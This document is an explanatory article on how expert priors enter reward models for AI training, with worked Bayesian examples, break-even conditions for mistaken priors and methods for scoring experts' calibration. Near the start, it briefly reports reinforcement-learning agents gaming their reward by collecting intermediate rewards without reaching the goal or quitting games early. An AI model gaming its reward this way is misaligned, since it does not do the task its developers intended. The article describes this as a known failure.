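# Encoding expert priors into reward models and the risk of entrenched bias

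## How reward models learn and where expert knowledge enters

A reward model is a learned function that scores the outputs of an AI system. During training, the system produces an answer, the reward model assigns it a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most reward models learn from preference data, which are records of which of two outputs a person (or another model standing in for a person) preferred. Developers can also supply expert knowledge before any such records exist. For instance, physicians might specify that a good answer to a patient names the symptoms that call for an ambulance. A reward model's prior is the set of assumptions about good outputs that it has before it learns from preference data. A sound prior can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed, but a mistaken one can leave an entrenched bias, which is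 an error that is very hard or impossible to correct with preference data.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, traditionally required a designer to write the reward as a formula. Such formulas can reward the wrong behavior. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that collect intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, or quit a game early to avoid losing points. The reward can instead be learned from people's comparisons. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) gives the example of ride comfort, which no engineer can write as a cost function, though a passenger can easily tell which of two suspension settings feels better. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the idea of learning from such judgments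 to two research groups that arrived at it independently in 2011. For language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic steps. Developers train a model that can follow users' questions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, and then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores.

### From comparisons to scores

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden quality score and that raters choose between outputs with some noise. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, and d = r(A) − r(B), then

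P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose a patient asks a medical assistant about chest pain, and the reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 1.0. With this difference of 1, the model predicts that a rater will choose A about 73% of the time. With equal scores the prediction is 50%, and with a difference of 3 it is 95%. Because the prediction depends only on the difference, adding 100 to both scores would not change it, and a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the reward model a proxy and recommends judging it by its accuracy on comparisons outside its training data, among other checks, instead of reading its raw scores as amounts of quality.

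To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number. For each record in the preference data, they score the chosen and rejected answers and compute the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Training lowers the average loss, which amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. In the chest-pain case, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Labels to which the model gave a low probability move the scores more, because the slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. Here the slope is 2.7 times as steep for a B label as for an A label (0.73 against 0.27).

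The model is convenient but only roughly true. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind it: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only differences in that number matter, and comparisons are independent of one another and of who makes them. Real raters often violate these assumptions. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that even with unlimited data and a single score that fits the raters perfectly, the theory guarantees correct preference probabilities only for the kinds of pairs that raters compared. For other pairs, the scores depend on the reward model's initial assumptions.

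### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Minimizing the loss picks out the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. Bayes' rule brings in what someone knew beforehand. Write w for the parameters of the reward model and D for the preference data:

P(w | D) = P(D | w) × P(w) / P(D)

P(w) is the prior, the probability of each setting of the parameters w before any comparison. P(D | w) is the likelihood, the probability of the recorded choices if w were the true setting. Under Bradley–Terry, it is the product of the logistic probabilities of all the comparisons. P(w | D) is the posterior, the probability of w given the data. P(D) does not depend on w and only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

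For example, physicians might be 90% confident that raters will favor long explanations over short ones by a score difference of 1, and leave a 10% chance that raters favor short ones by the same amount. The odds on the physicians' view start at 9 to 1. Each time a rater picks the short explanation, those odds fall by a factor of about 2.7. After three such choices in a row, the odds are 0.45 to 1, so the physicians' view is now less probable than the alternative. With 99.9% initial confidence, this would take seven choices. No number of choices would be enough if the physicians started at 100%, because the alternative would have a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood still gives zero.

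Few developers carry out this calculation in full for a language model with billions of parameters. Cercola and colleagues approximate the posterior for the last layer only, which has about 512 parameters in their setup. They also note the standard result that minimizing a loss with a penalty, such as one on large parameters, amounts to finding the most probable parameters under some prior. Much ordinary training therefore includes a prior, whether or not anyone deliberately chose it.

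### Why builders want priors

Expert labels are scarce and slow to produce. Annotators collecting general-purpose preference data for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair, and each pair cost $0.10 to $0.70. In *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), licensed physicians judged pairs of answers to medical questions, and each comparison took about 30 minutes and cost $4. At that pace, 100,000 comparisons would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of one physician's full-time work. Four dollars is also a low price for half an hour of a doctor's time. The medical experts who checked health claims for *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) earned $22 to $35 an hour and spent about 20 minutes on each claim, or roughly $7 to $12 per claim. Recruiting five of them took four weeks and 117 applications.

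Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a judgment from an AI model costs less than one cent. But by Lambert's rule of thumb, AI-generated preferences have little noise and a lot of bias, while human preference data are noisy but have little bias. Collecting more data averages out noise but doesn't reduce bias. If an hour's conversation with a physician can replace a thousand comparisons, builders would understandably prefer the conversation.

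### Five entry points

Prior knowledge can enter a reward model through a probability distribution over the reward parameters, the set of features the model may use, a written rubric or set of principles, the pretrained language model it starts from, and the choice of outputs for raters to compare.

The textbook form of a prior is a distribution over parameters, which *MaPPO* (2025) notes is usually constructed by experts with domain knowledge. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies robot arms that carry objects such as a cup of coffee. The reward is a weighted sum of features like the distance to a laptop or to a person, and the prior is a bell curve over the weights. It is narrow for features that earlier demonstrations taught well, flat for those the teacher neglected, and concentrated near zero for those that look irrelevant. For a medical assistant, physicians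 might state that the weight on naming emergency symptoms is almost certainly positive and probably about twice the weight on politeness. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) instead centers the prior on a complete reward function supplied in advance and learns only a correction, while *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) attaches a Beta distribution, a standard prior for an unknown probability, to the Bradley–Terry model.

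The feature set is a more rigid kind of prior. Merker and colleagues assume that someone has already supplied a list of candidate features, and the reward can depend only on those features. A medical reward model with features for accuracy, completeness and tone cannot favor an answer because it recommends a drug that the patient can afford. Cost is then a blind spot, a factor that affects the quality of an output but that the experts left out or ruled out. A neural reward model that takes the whole text as input has no such explicit list, so the restriction applies mainly where builders score answers on named criteria and combine the scores.

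Builders can also write down their expectations in a rubric or a constitution. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for grading an output. A constitution, as the AI company Anthropic uses the term, is a set of general principles that a language model applies to pick the better of two answers, and its picks become preference data. In the medical project of Geng and colleagues, a language model drafted a rubric that penalized an answer for disclosing that it came from an AI, because the user had asked for a doctor. An expert reviewer rejected that rule.

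A reward model starts from a pretrained language model, which brings a prior that no expert wrote. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models inherit values from this prior even when the preference data are identical. Two medical assistants trained on the same physicians' choices but built on different language models could therefore differ in how strongly they favor a patient's independence over comfort and family support.

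The choice of comparisons is the easiest entry point to overlook, because it looks like logistics. When a reward is a weighted sum of features, a feature on which both options agree cancels out of the score difference, so the rater's choice carries no information about its weight. If every pair that physicians see contains two answers with the correct dose, a medical assistant cannot learn from their labels how bad a wrong dose is. Pukdee and colleagues saw an effect of this sort in real data. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on general instruction-following. The two datasets that emphasize safety gave accuracies of 74.0% and 74.8%, and the other two 78.4% and 82.2%. The top score may be partly due to that dataset sharing a source with the test set. The dataset that gave 78.4% had no such advantage, but its comparisons best covered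 the differences that mattered in the test, even though its typical score gaps were the smallest of the four.

### Slow correction and no correction

A wrong prior can do two kinds of damage. One is slow correction, where the prior gives the truth a small but positive probability and the comparisons are relevant, so enough of them will correct the error. This applies to the physicians who were 99.9% sure about long explanations and to the robots that Merker and colleagues used as a baseline. The robots' prior came straight from imperfect demonstrations, so they had to use their early questions to correct it before they could learn anything new. Replacing it with the better-informed prior improved results in simulation by up to 30.8%, with the largest gains when the robot could ask only a few questions. We would expect this pattern if further answers gradually correct the bad prior.

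In the other kind of case, no amount of the data that builders plan to collect will correct the mistake. This happens when a prior assigns absolute certainty, when the model lacks a relevant feature, or when the comparisons never vary the thing in question. It also happens when graders use a faulty rubric to produce the labels, because each new label repeats the mistake.

In a synthetic experiment, Pukdee and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on between 128 and 131,072 comparisons. When a single score could explain the simulated preferences, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 percentage points with the least data to 2.8 with the most. When no single score could explain them, the error fell only from 10.2 points to 6.6, even though the model kept getting closer to the best score function available to it. The error was still falling slowly at the end, so it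 would level off somewhere below 6.6 points, but the theory implies that it would stay above zero. The form of the model caused this limit, and expert opinion played no part. Experts who leave out a feature limit the model in the same way, because it converges on the best answer it can express.

Small design decisions can determine whether data can override a prior. *Residual Reward Models* derives a squared penalty on the learned correction to the supplied reward, and strong enough evidence can overcome that penalty. But in practice the method passes the correction through the tanh function, which bounds it, so no amount of data could fully correct a large enough error in the supplied reward.

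Cost also blurs the boundary between biases that more data can correct and those it can't. If undoing a bias takes 10,000 physician comparisons, that is 5,000 hours at the pace Geng and colleagues report, and a builder who can pay for only 500 can't correct it, but at least knows what data to buy. When correction is impossible, more of the same data is wasted, and the usual checks may not reveal the problem. A missing feature makes the raters look inconsistent, which is easy to mistake for noise. A gap in the comparisons is harder to detect, because the held-out pairs normally come from the same pool as the training pairs and have the same gap. The medical assistant's reward model could predict every held-out comparison correctly without having learned anything about wrong doses.

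## What a prior saves when it is right and costs when it is wrong

A prior reduces the number of comparisons needed by replacing data that nobody has collected. The more confident the experts are, the more data it replaces. Whether the prior helps depends on both how confident the experts are and how wrong they are, and for a single reward parameter, a few lines of algebra give the exact condition.

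### Prior weight

Suppose a medical assistant can answer a question briefly or in detail, and its developers want to know the share θ of users who prefer the detailed answer. Before collecting data, the developers ask physicians for a best guess m and a standard deviation τ around it. With a bell-shaped prior, the physicians are about 68% sure that θ lies within τ of m and 95% sure that it lies within 2τ. The developers then run n comparisons and score each one 1 if the user picks the detailed answer and 0 if not. Each score has variance σ² around θ, so the average score ȳ has variance σ²/n.

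If the prior and the noise in ȳ both follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives

posterior mean = (n × ȳ + n0 × m) / (n + n0), where n0 = σ²/τ²

The formula treats the physicians' guess as if it were the average of n0 earlier comparisons, where n0 is the prior weight. If the physicians halve τ, and so claim to be twice as precise, their guess gets four times the weight. Jones, Trangucci and Chen (2020), in *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact*, use the same model to show that n0 can understate the prior's influence. When the guess is far from the data, the prior can shift the estimate by an arbitrarily large amount, which n0 ordinary comparisons would almost never do.

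For a share, analysts usually replace the bell curve with a Beta(a, b) distribution. Its mean is a/(a + b), and it carries the weight of a + b observations, as *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* explains. Each user who picks the detailed answer adds one to a, and each user who picks the brief one adds one to b. Beta(80, 20) expresses a guess of 80% with n0 = 100, as though the physicians had already seen 80 of 100 users pick the detailed answer. A common way to obtain such a prior, described in *Bayesian Power-Based Sample Size Determination for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, is to specify its mean and equivalent number of observations directly. A neural reward model can work with a similar count. The one in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* outputs a confidence score with its utility score to represent how much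 evidence supports a prediction.

The same reasoning applies approximately to a score difference in the Bradley–Terry model, but the noise is larger. If raters pick answer A with probability p, the noise variance of one comparison, on the scale of the score difference, is 1/(p(1 − p)). This variance is 4 for evenly matched answers and 6.25 for an 80–20 split. For two answers close in quality, a prior with a standard deviation of 0.2 on their score difference counts for as much as 4/0.04 = 100 comparisons, while a prior with a standard deviation of 1 counts for only four.

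### The break-even condition

The usual yardstick for an estimate is its mean squared error, the squared distance from the truth averaged over many repetitions of the data collection. Without a prior, the developers would use ȳ, whose mean squared error is σ²/n. With the prior, the data have a weight of w = n/(n + n0) and the guess has the remaining 1 − w. Write b = m − θ for the error in the guess. Then

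mean squared error with the prior = w² × σ²/n + (1 − w)² × b²

The prior reduces the noise, because w is below one, but lets in part of the guess's error. It comes out ahead when (1 − w)² × b² is less than (1 − w²) × σ²/n. Dividing both sides by (1 − w)² leaves the factor (1 + w)/(1 − w) on the right, which equals 1 + 2n/n0. Since σ²/n0 = τ², the condition becomes

b² < 2τ² + σ²/n

Samaniego and Reneau published an equivalent result in 1994. *A Note on the Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches* (Neath and Langenfeld, 2012) reviews and extends that result.

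The physicians' best guess appears only on the left of this inequality. The right side contains their stated uncertainty and the noise in the data, so a bad guess can pass the test while a fairly good one fails. If 70% of users prefer the detailed answer, a physician who said "50%, give or take 20 points" is off by 20 points but improves the estimate at any sample size, because 20² is less than 2 × 20². A colleague who said "80%, give or take 4 points" is off by only 10 points but makes the estimate worse once the developers have more than about 30 comparisons.

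The limit also tightens as data come in. When n, the number of comparisons, is a tenth of the prior weight n0, the guess can be wrong by almost 3.5 stated standard deviations and still help. The limit falls to 1.73 standard deviations when n equals n0, and to 1.41 with unlimited data. The same prior can therefore help in the first week of data collection and do harm in the tenth. By then the harm is shrinking, though, because the prior's share of the estimate keeps falling.

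Now suppose the physicians judge their own uncertainty correctly, so that their squared errors average τ² over many such questions. The average mean squared error with the prior is then σ²/(n + n0), the same as n0 extra comparisons would have achieved without it. If their errors are typically 1.5 times as large as they state, the squared errors average 2.25τ², and the prior increases the average error once n exceeds four times n0. Experts often give ranges that are much too narrow, so this case is not extreme.

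Neath and Langenfeld stress that some prior weight improves the estimate however bad the guess is. The Bayesian estimate does worse than the data alone only if its author is both "misguided" and "stubborn". In one of their examples, the guess is three standard errors from the truth, and the prior helps as long as the data get more than 80% of the weight. But a bad guess can help only a little. In that example, the best weighting gives the data 90% and lowers the mean squared error by 10%. Choosing that weighting would also require knowing in advance how far the guess is from the truth, because the ideal τ equals that distance.

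### When the experts are wrong

Let the physicians expect 80% of users to prefer the detailed answer, and let the developers encode this as Beta(80, 20). The prior is then 95% sure that the share lies between about 72% and 87%, and it gives less than a one-in-a-billion chance that most users prefer the brief answer. In fact, only 40% of users prefer the detailed one. If the sample matches that share exactly, the posterior mean after n comparisons is

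(80 + 0.4n) / (100 + n)

After 100 comparisons, in which users have picked the brief answer 60 times, the estimated probability that they prefer the detailed one is still 60%. If users keep choosing at the same rate, the estimate falls below 50% only after 300 comparisons. Had the developers encoded the same guess as Beta(8, 2), with a prior weight of 10, it would have done so after 30.

In general, the crossing point is n0 × (m − 0.5)/(0.5 − θ). A prior with ten times the weight therefore takes ten times as many comparisons to reverse. The delay also grows without limit as the true share approaches one half. If 49% of users preferred the detailed answer, Beta(80, 20) would take 3,000 comparisons to reverse, although a wrong choice would matter less because users would be almost evenly split.

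Real samples scatter around the true share, so after 300 comparisons the estimate is about equally likely to fall on the right or wrong side of one half. For a 95% chance of getting the direction right, the developers would need about 475 comparisons with Beta(80, 20), about 115 with Beta(8, 2) and about 65 with no prior. The Beta(80, 20) prior, which counts for 100 comparisons, therefore adds roughly 410 to the number needed in this case.

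### When the experts are right

If 80% of users do prefer the detailed answer, the prior's saving depends on what the developers want to know. To estimate the share with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, they need 400 comparisons without a prior and 300 with Beta(80, 20), so the prior saves 100 comparisons, its full weight. In Geng and colleagues' medical project, a physician took half an hour per comparison, so that saving would come to 50 hours of work. But if the developers only want to know which answer most users prefer, fewer than ten comparisons give them a 95% chance of getting it right without a prior. A correct prior therefore saves fewer than ten comparisons on that question, while a badly wrong one can add hundreds.

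Experts are rarely exactly right, so the intermediate cases matter more. The table shows how many comparisons it would take, with no prior, to match the mean squared error of each prior combined with 100 comparisons. A number below 100 means the prior made the estimate worse.

| True share preferring detail | Beta(80, 20) plus 100 comparisons | Beta(8, 2) plus 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 | 121 |
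| 75% | 171 | 119 |
| 70% | 69 | 116 |
| 60% | 23 | 104 |
| 40% | 6 | 73 |

A Beta(80, 20) prior breaks even when the expert is off by about 8 points. If the expert is off by 5 points, the prior adds the equivalent of 71 comparisons, and if the expert is off by 10, using it is equivalent to losing 31. The cautious prior never adds much, but it does no harm until the error exceeds about 23 points, and even when the experts have the direction wrong, the loss is equivalent to only about a quarter of the data.

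The 400 in the top row reflects a lucky guess, because a prior centered exactly on the truth always pulls the estimate toward it. Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae (2014), in *Being an informed Bayesian*, call such a prior super-informative. Their measure also counts the uncertainty left in the posterior. By that measure, a prior with n0 = 100 that is centered on the truth adds the equivalent of about 167 comparisons to 100 actual ones. The measure can be negative when the prior conflicts with the data. In their example, a conflict cancels out 30% of 100 data points, leaving a result only as certain as one from 70 points and a default prior.

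### Savings from choosing better comparisons

Seven papers from 2020 to 2026 report savings in reward learning similar to those in the table. No human expert stated the prior in any of them. In several, the savings came from asking better questions, which requires a model of uncertainty but no knowledge of what people like.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, by Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, illustrates the difference with a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot has time for only one of two sensible routes. Both pass the cherry and neither passes the pear, so the choice depends on the apple and the corn. The robot can therefore ask about only those two items instead of all four. Its prior has a mean of zero for every item, so it doesn't favor any item at the start.

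In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) compared two learners on two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into a basket. Both learners had the same prior, a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar behaviors earn similar rewards. One was trained on comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of behaviors, and the other on comparisons between the pairs expected to be most informative. The second learned with fewer comparisons in both tasks. Because the priors were identical, the whole advantage came from the choice of pairs.

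Cercola and colleagues applied the idea to a small language model with 70 million parameters. After 1,400 comparisons, the ordinary reward model predicted 56.1% of held-out preferences correctly, and the version that used its own uncertainty to choose pairs predicted 59.7%, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 comparisons, the best setting reached 63.5%, against 54.9% for the ordinary model. This larger gap comes from a single run, and the ordinary model scored lower than it had with 1,400 comparisons, which suggests considerable noise. Another reward model supplied the preferences in place of a human annotator. The Bayesian calculation described uncertainty around parameters the model had already learned, and no expert contributed to it.

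*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reports the most extensive of these tests, of a method called PreferenceEKF. A neural reward model has thousands of parameters or more, too many to track the uncertainty in every combination, so PreferenceEKF learns only along 200 directions in the parameter space. Its prior over these directions is a bell curve centered on zero. After every answer, it updates this to a new bell curve with an extended Kalman filter, a method engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. Zhou and Biyik ran 12 simulated control tasks with 60 computer-labeled comparisons each, and repeated every task with 12 random seeds.

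PreferenceEKF trained about five times as fast as an ensemble of separate reward models. Averaged over the tasks, it also predicted held-out preferences as well as or better than four other Bayesian methods, whether its questions were chosen actively or at random, so part of the gain came from better tracking of uncertainty. Active choice increased the gain in most tasks, but only one of the three selection rules that Zhou and Biyik tried was at least as good as random choice for all five methods. The better reward models also didn't lead to better behavior, since agents trained on the reward models from all the active methods performed about equally well.

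The 200 directions are a strong assumption, even though no expert supplied a prior here. In the main experiments, they come from a short training run on a small initial set of labeled pairs. Later answers can move the reward model only along those directions, so they can't correct an error that lies outside them.

### Savings from the content of the prior

The claim that a prior can halve the amount of feedback needed comes from *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022). A person who prefers one sequence of actions to another doesn't point out which moments made the difference, and many reward functions fit the same choice. To address this, the paper's framework, PRIOR, uses two auxiliary models to estimate which moments matter, one trained to predict the next state and the other to predict the preference label. It then adds penalties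 to the loss that push the learned rewards toward those estimates.

In an 8-by-8 grid, an agent had to travel from one corner to the opposite one, and a simulated teacher with perfect judgment preferred sequences that stayed closer to the goal. PRIOR needed 40 comparisons to recover the right kind of reward function, while PEBBLE, the established algorithm it builds on, needed 96. Both collected feedback the same way, so the reduction can be credited to the prior. But this was a preliminary test on a toy problem, and the content of the prior came from models. People supplied only the eight symbols, such as one for being at the top edge, that the models used to describe the grid.

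A side experiment in the same paper tested something closer to what an expert might contribute. The true reward was never positive, and PEBBLE's main failing was that it assigned positive rewards everywhere. When Verma and Metcalf restricted the learned rewards to values between −1 and 0, PEBBLE also found the best route, although PRIOR still recovered the shape of the reward function better. One correct fact about the reward was enough to fix the agent's behavior. Verma and Metcalf knew this fact because they had written the reward themselves. If the goal had carried a positive reward, the same restriction would have excluded the true reward function.

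Two years later, Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, tested a simpler version on harder tasks with simulated robot arms and walking robots. Their method estimates importance using a world model, a network that learns to predict what happens next. The network's attention weights indicate which earlier moments it relied on, and the prior is the assumption that a person judging the sequence would have relied on the same ones. With the same number of comparisons, the method averaged a normalized success rate of 0.66 on the robot-arm tasks, against 0.53 to 0.56 for four other methods. On some tasks, it reached 80% success with as little as half the feedback. On a window-opening task, it did better with 20% of the labels wrong than PEBBLE did with none wrong.

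Here, too, the prior accounts for most of the improvement. All the methods extended PEBBLE and received the same amount of feedback, although an agent that learns faster also produces different behavior for the teacher to compare. In a control experiment, Verma and Metcalf replaced the attention weights with equal weights for every moment, and most of the advantage disappeared, so the content of the prior helped more than the mere presence of an extra penalty. When they made the penalty so large that it outweighed the preference data, the agent learned nothing, because the prior indicates which moments matter but not whether they were good or bad. The teacher was again a computer program that applied a known reward. Verma and Metcalf raise the open question of whether human attention resembles a world model's. If the two differ, the prior would assign credit to the wrong moments.

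The robot experiments of Merker and colleagues show that a prior can be more useful when it represents uncertainty about features the demonstrations neglected. The standard method derived its prior from ten simulated demonstrations that had neglected one or two important features, while the informed prior was flat on those features. Averaged over 20 configurations, the informed prior improved the reward of the chosen movements over the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten.

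Two of the control conditions help explain the gain. One only pulled irrelevant features toward zero and left the faulty inferences in place. It beat the standard method but not the informed prior, so Merker and colleagues conclude that much of the gain came from removing misleading information. In the other, the robot kept the faulty prior but directed its questions at the neglected features. It learned more slowly than with the informed prior, so better questions did not fully make up for a prior that was confident and wrong. The effects of the prior and the questions are still partly mixed, because a flat prior on a feature automatically leads the robot to ask about it.

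The informed prior can also fail if the robot mistakes a well-taught feature for a neglected one. The robot then discards a sound estimate and must use its questions to relearn it. In a study with 12 human participants, the informed prior improved the learned reward significantly, but Merker and colleagues had told the robot which features were neglected, so the study measured the prior's benefit when the diagnosis is correct. In the simulations, the robot identified neglected features from the variation in the demonstrations. A physician who says "80%, give or take 4 points" provides no such variation to examine, so the developers need other evidence of whether the 4-point margin can be trusted.

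## Eliciting expert judgments and scoring their calibration

Risk analysts rely on experts when nobody has measured the quantity they need, so they also have to judge whether a margin like the physician's 4 points can be trusted. In 1988 Cooke, Mendel and Thijs proposed scoring experts on seed questions, which come from the experts' field and have answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. This approach became the Classical Model. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, list its uses in volcanology, public health and aeronautics, and note that the US National Academies recommended it in 2017 for work on the social cost of carbon. The evidence for the method comes from risk analysis and psychology, so applying it to reward models is an extrapolation.

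### Asking for something that can be checked

The claim that "detail matters a lot" is too vague for users' behavior to disprove. It is better to ask, "In what share of comparisons will users choose the detailed answer?" The developers still have to specify which users and medical questions they mean, what counts as detailed, and whether users may declare a tie. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, strongly recommend a dry run with one or two people from the field, mainly to find wording that experts could read in different ways.

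The physician then gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the true share. The share has a 5% chance of being below the first, an equal chance of being above or below the second (the median), and a 5% chance of being above the third. Suppose the physician answers 73%, 80% and 86%. The outer two form a 90% interval. Under a bell curve, such an interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so the physician's standard deviation τ is 13/3.29, or about 4 percentage points. That corresponds to the Beta(80, 20) prior, with a prior weight of about 100.

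This approach is an example of predictive elicitation. *elicito* (2025), a paper on a software package for eliciting priors, defines the term as asking experts about outcomes instead of model parameters. Few physicians have an intuition for score differences in the Bradley–Terry model, but developers can calculate one from a share p as ln(p/(1 − p)). The physician's three percentiles become score differences of 0.99, 1.39 and 1.82. They remain the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles because a higher share always means a larger difference. The conversion isolates the effect of detail only if the two answers in each pair are otherwise alike. If the detailed answers also tend to be more accurate, the physician's 80% reflects both qualities.

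Facts and values also need separate questions, as Hanea, Hemming and Nane stress in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (2021). Developers can later observe what users choose, but how much detail patients ought to receive is a value judgment, and a physician may slip from predicting the first to judging the second without noticing. The value judgment may well belong in the reward model, but no seed question can score it, and it is not obvious what it would mean to weight it as equal to 100 comparisons.

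A physician may also have no special insight into users. Colson and Cooke relay a warning that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on behavior. Physicians know which symptoms call for an ambulance, but they can't infer from that which of two answers a worried parent will pick. If physicians will label the preference data, developers can instead ask what physicians will choose, for example, "In what share of pairs will a physician prefer the answer that names the emergency symptoms?"

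Percentiles can also cause technical problems. Hanea and Nane describe experts who give 0% as the 5th percentile of a small share, or 100% as the 95th percentile of a large one. Taken literally, the second answer leaves a 5% chance that the share exceeds 100%. Small counts are also a problem. If the question is how many of ten users will choose the brief answer, a physician whose median is one can only give zero as the 5th percentile. Asking for a percentage of a large number of comparisons avoids this. Hanea and colleagues recommend framing probabilities as frequencies wherever possible, because percentiles then have a clear meaning. For a one-off event, they still suggest asking for upper and lower bounds, to make the expert think harder, but using only the best estimate in the model.

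Some protocols change the order of the questions to reduce overconfidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a four-step format for this purpose. In the usual version, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and then state how sure they are that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. They can therefore give a range that feels natural and assign it, for example, 60% confidence, instead of trying to imagine a 90% interval.

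### Choosing seed questions

Seed questions are useful only if performance on them predicts performance on the questions of interest. Two findings support taking them from the same field. Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better than other people on almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, and that their results don't predict how well they do in their own field. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment at a technical training institution in which teachers clearly beat students on technical questions, in both calibration and informativeness.

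Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions that call for predictions in the same field as the questions of interest, where nobody yet has the answers. They treat past results from a neighboring field as a last resort. Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes that used the preferred kind. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions about fish landings, angling and wildlife watching in 2006, before government agencies had published the figures. The questions of interest concerned the same quantities in 2025, and what they would have been if ships had never brought in the invasive species.

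Developers of reward models are well placed to do the same because they produce such data themselves. They can ask physicians to predict results from the next labeling batch, such as the share of users who will choose an answer with a dosage table, or one that opens with an apology. But the batches must be large. If a seed answer comes from only 100 comparisons, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 4 points, as much as the physician's stated uncertainty. A perfectly calibrated physician's 90% intervals would then contain the measured share only about 76% of the time, compared with 89% for 1,600 comparisons. Alternatively, developers can ask for the share in that particular batch and tell the experts its size so that they can allow for chance.

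The format of the test questions should also match that of the judgments being elicited. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of estimate carries over to another, and cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. A physician who predicts shares well has therefore not shown skill at weighting rubric items.

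The number of seed questions is partly a matter of convention. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten. Colson (2016), in *How to conduct a classical model study*, gives at least ten as a rule of thumb, and Hanea and Nane argue for at least 15 if there are no more than 35 questions of interest and the experts have a full day. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites one suggestion that the method probably needs more than ten to work well, and another that extra questions eventually stop helping. The main constraint is the experts' time. Hanea and colleagues quote 20 questions a day as a reasonable load, though they know of no study that has measured how the number of questions affects the answers. They add that little is known about what makes a good seed question.

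Extra seed questions add less information if their answers share a cause. Suppose all the batches come from one group of raters who work quickly and favor short answers. Every physician will overestimate the appeal of detail on every question, and one surprise will be counted as ten separate errors. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, found that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three social-science studies carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although the estimate depends on how one models the dependence. Under Calleo's model, if the experts' errors on any two questions have a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of seed questions provides more information than about 15 independent ones. Spreading the questions over different rater groups, medical topics and months is therefore more useful than adding questions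 about the same batch.

### The calibration score

The three percentiles divide the possible answers to each seed question into four bins: below the 5th percentile, between the 5th and the median, between the median and the 95th, and above the 95th. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values will fall into these bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time in the long run. Cooke's calibration score measures how far the actual shares differ from these percentages.

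For each bin, the analyst calculates s × ln(s/p), where s is the actual share and p is the expected share, counting an empty bin as zero. The sum over the four bins is the relative information, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of shares match and grows as they diverge. The test statistic is 2M times this sum, where M is the number of seed questions.

Suppose two physicians answer the same ten seed questions. For physician A, one true value falls in the lowest bin, four in each of the two middle bins, and one in the highest. For physician B, the counts are two, three, two and three.

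| Bin | Expected share | A's share | A's term | B's share | B's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5th percentile | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.2 | 0.277 |
| 5th to 50th | 0.45 | 0.4 | −0.047 | 0.3 | −0.122 |
| 50th to 95th | 0.45 | 0.4 | −0.047 | 0.2 | −0.162 |
| Above 95th | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.3 | 0.538 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.044 | 1 | 0.531 |

With ten questions, 2M is 20, so the statistic is 0.89 for A and 10.62 for B. If an expert is calibrated and the questions are independent, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. There are three because the four shares must add up to one, so only three can vary freely. The calibration score is the probability that a value from this distribution exceeds the expert's statistic. It is about 0.83 for A and 0.014 for B.

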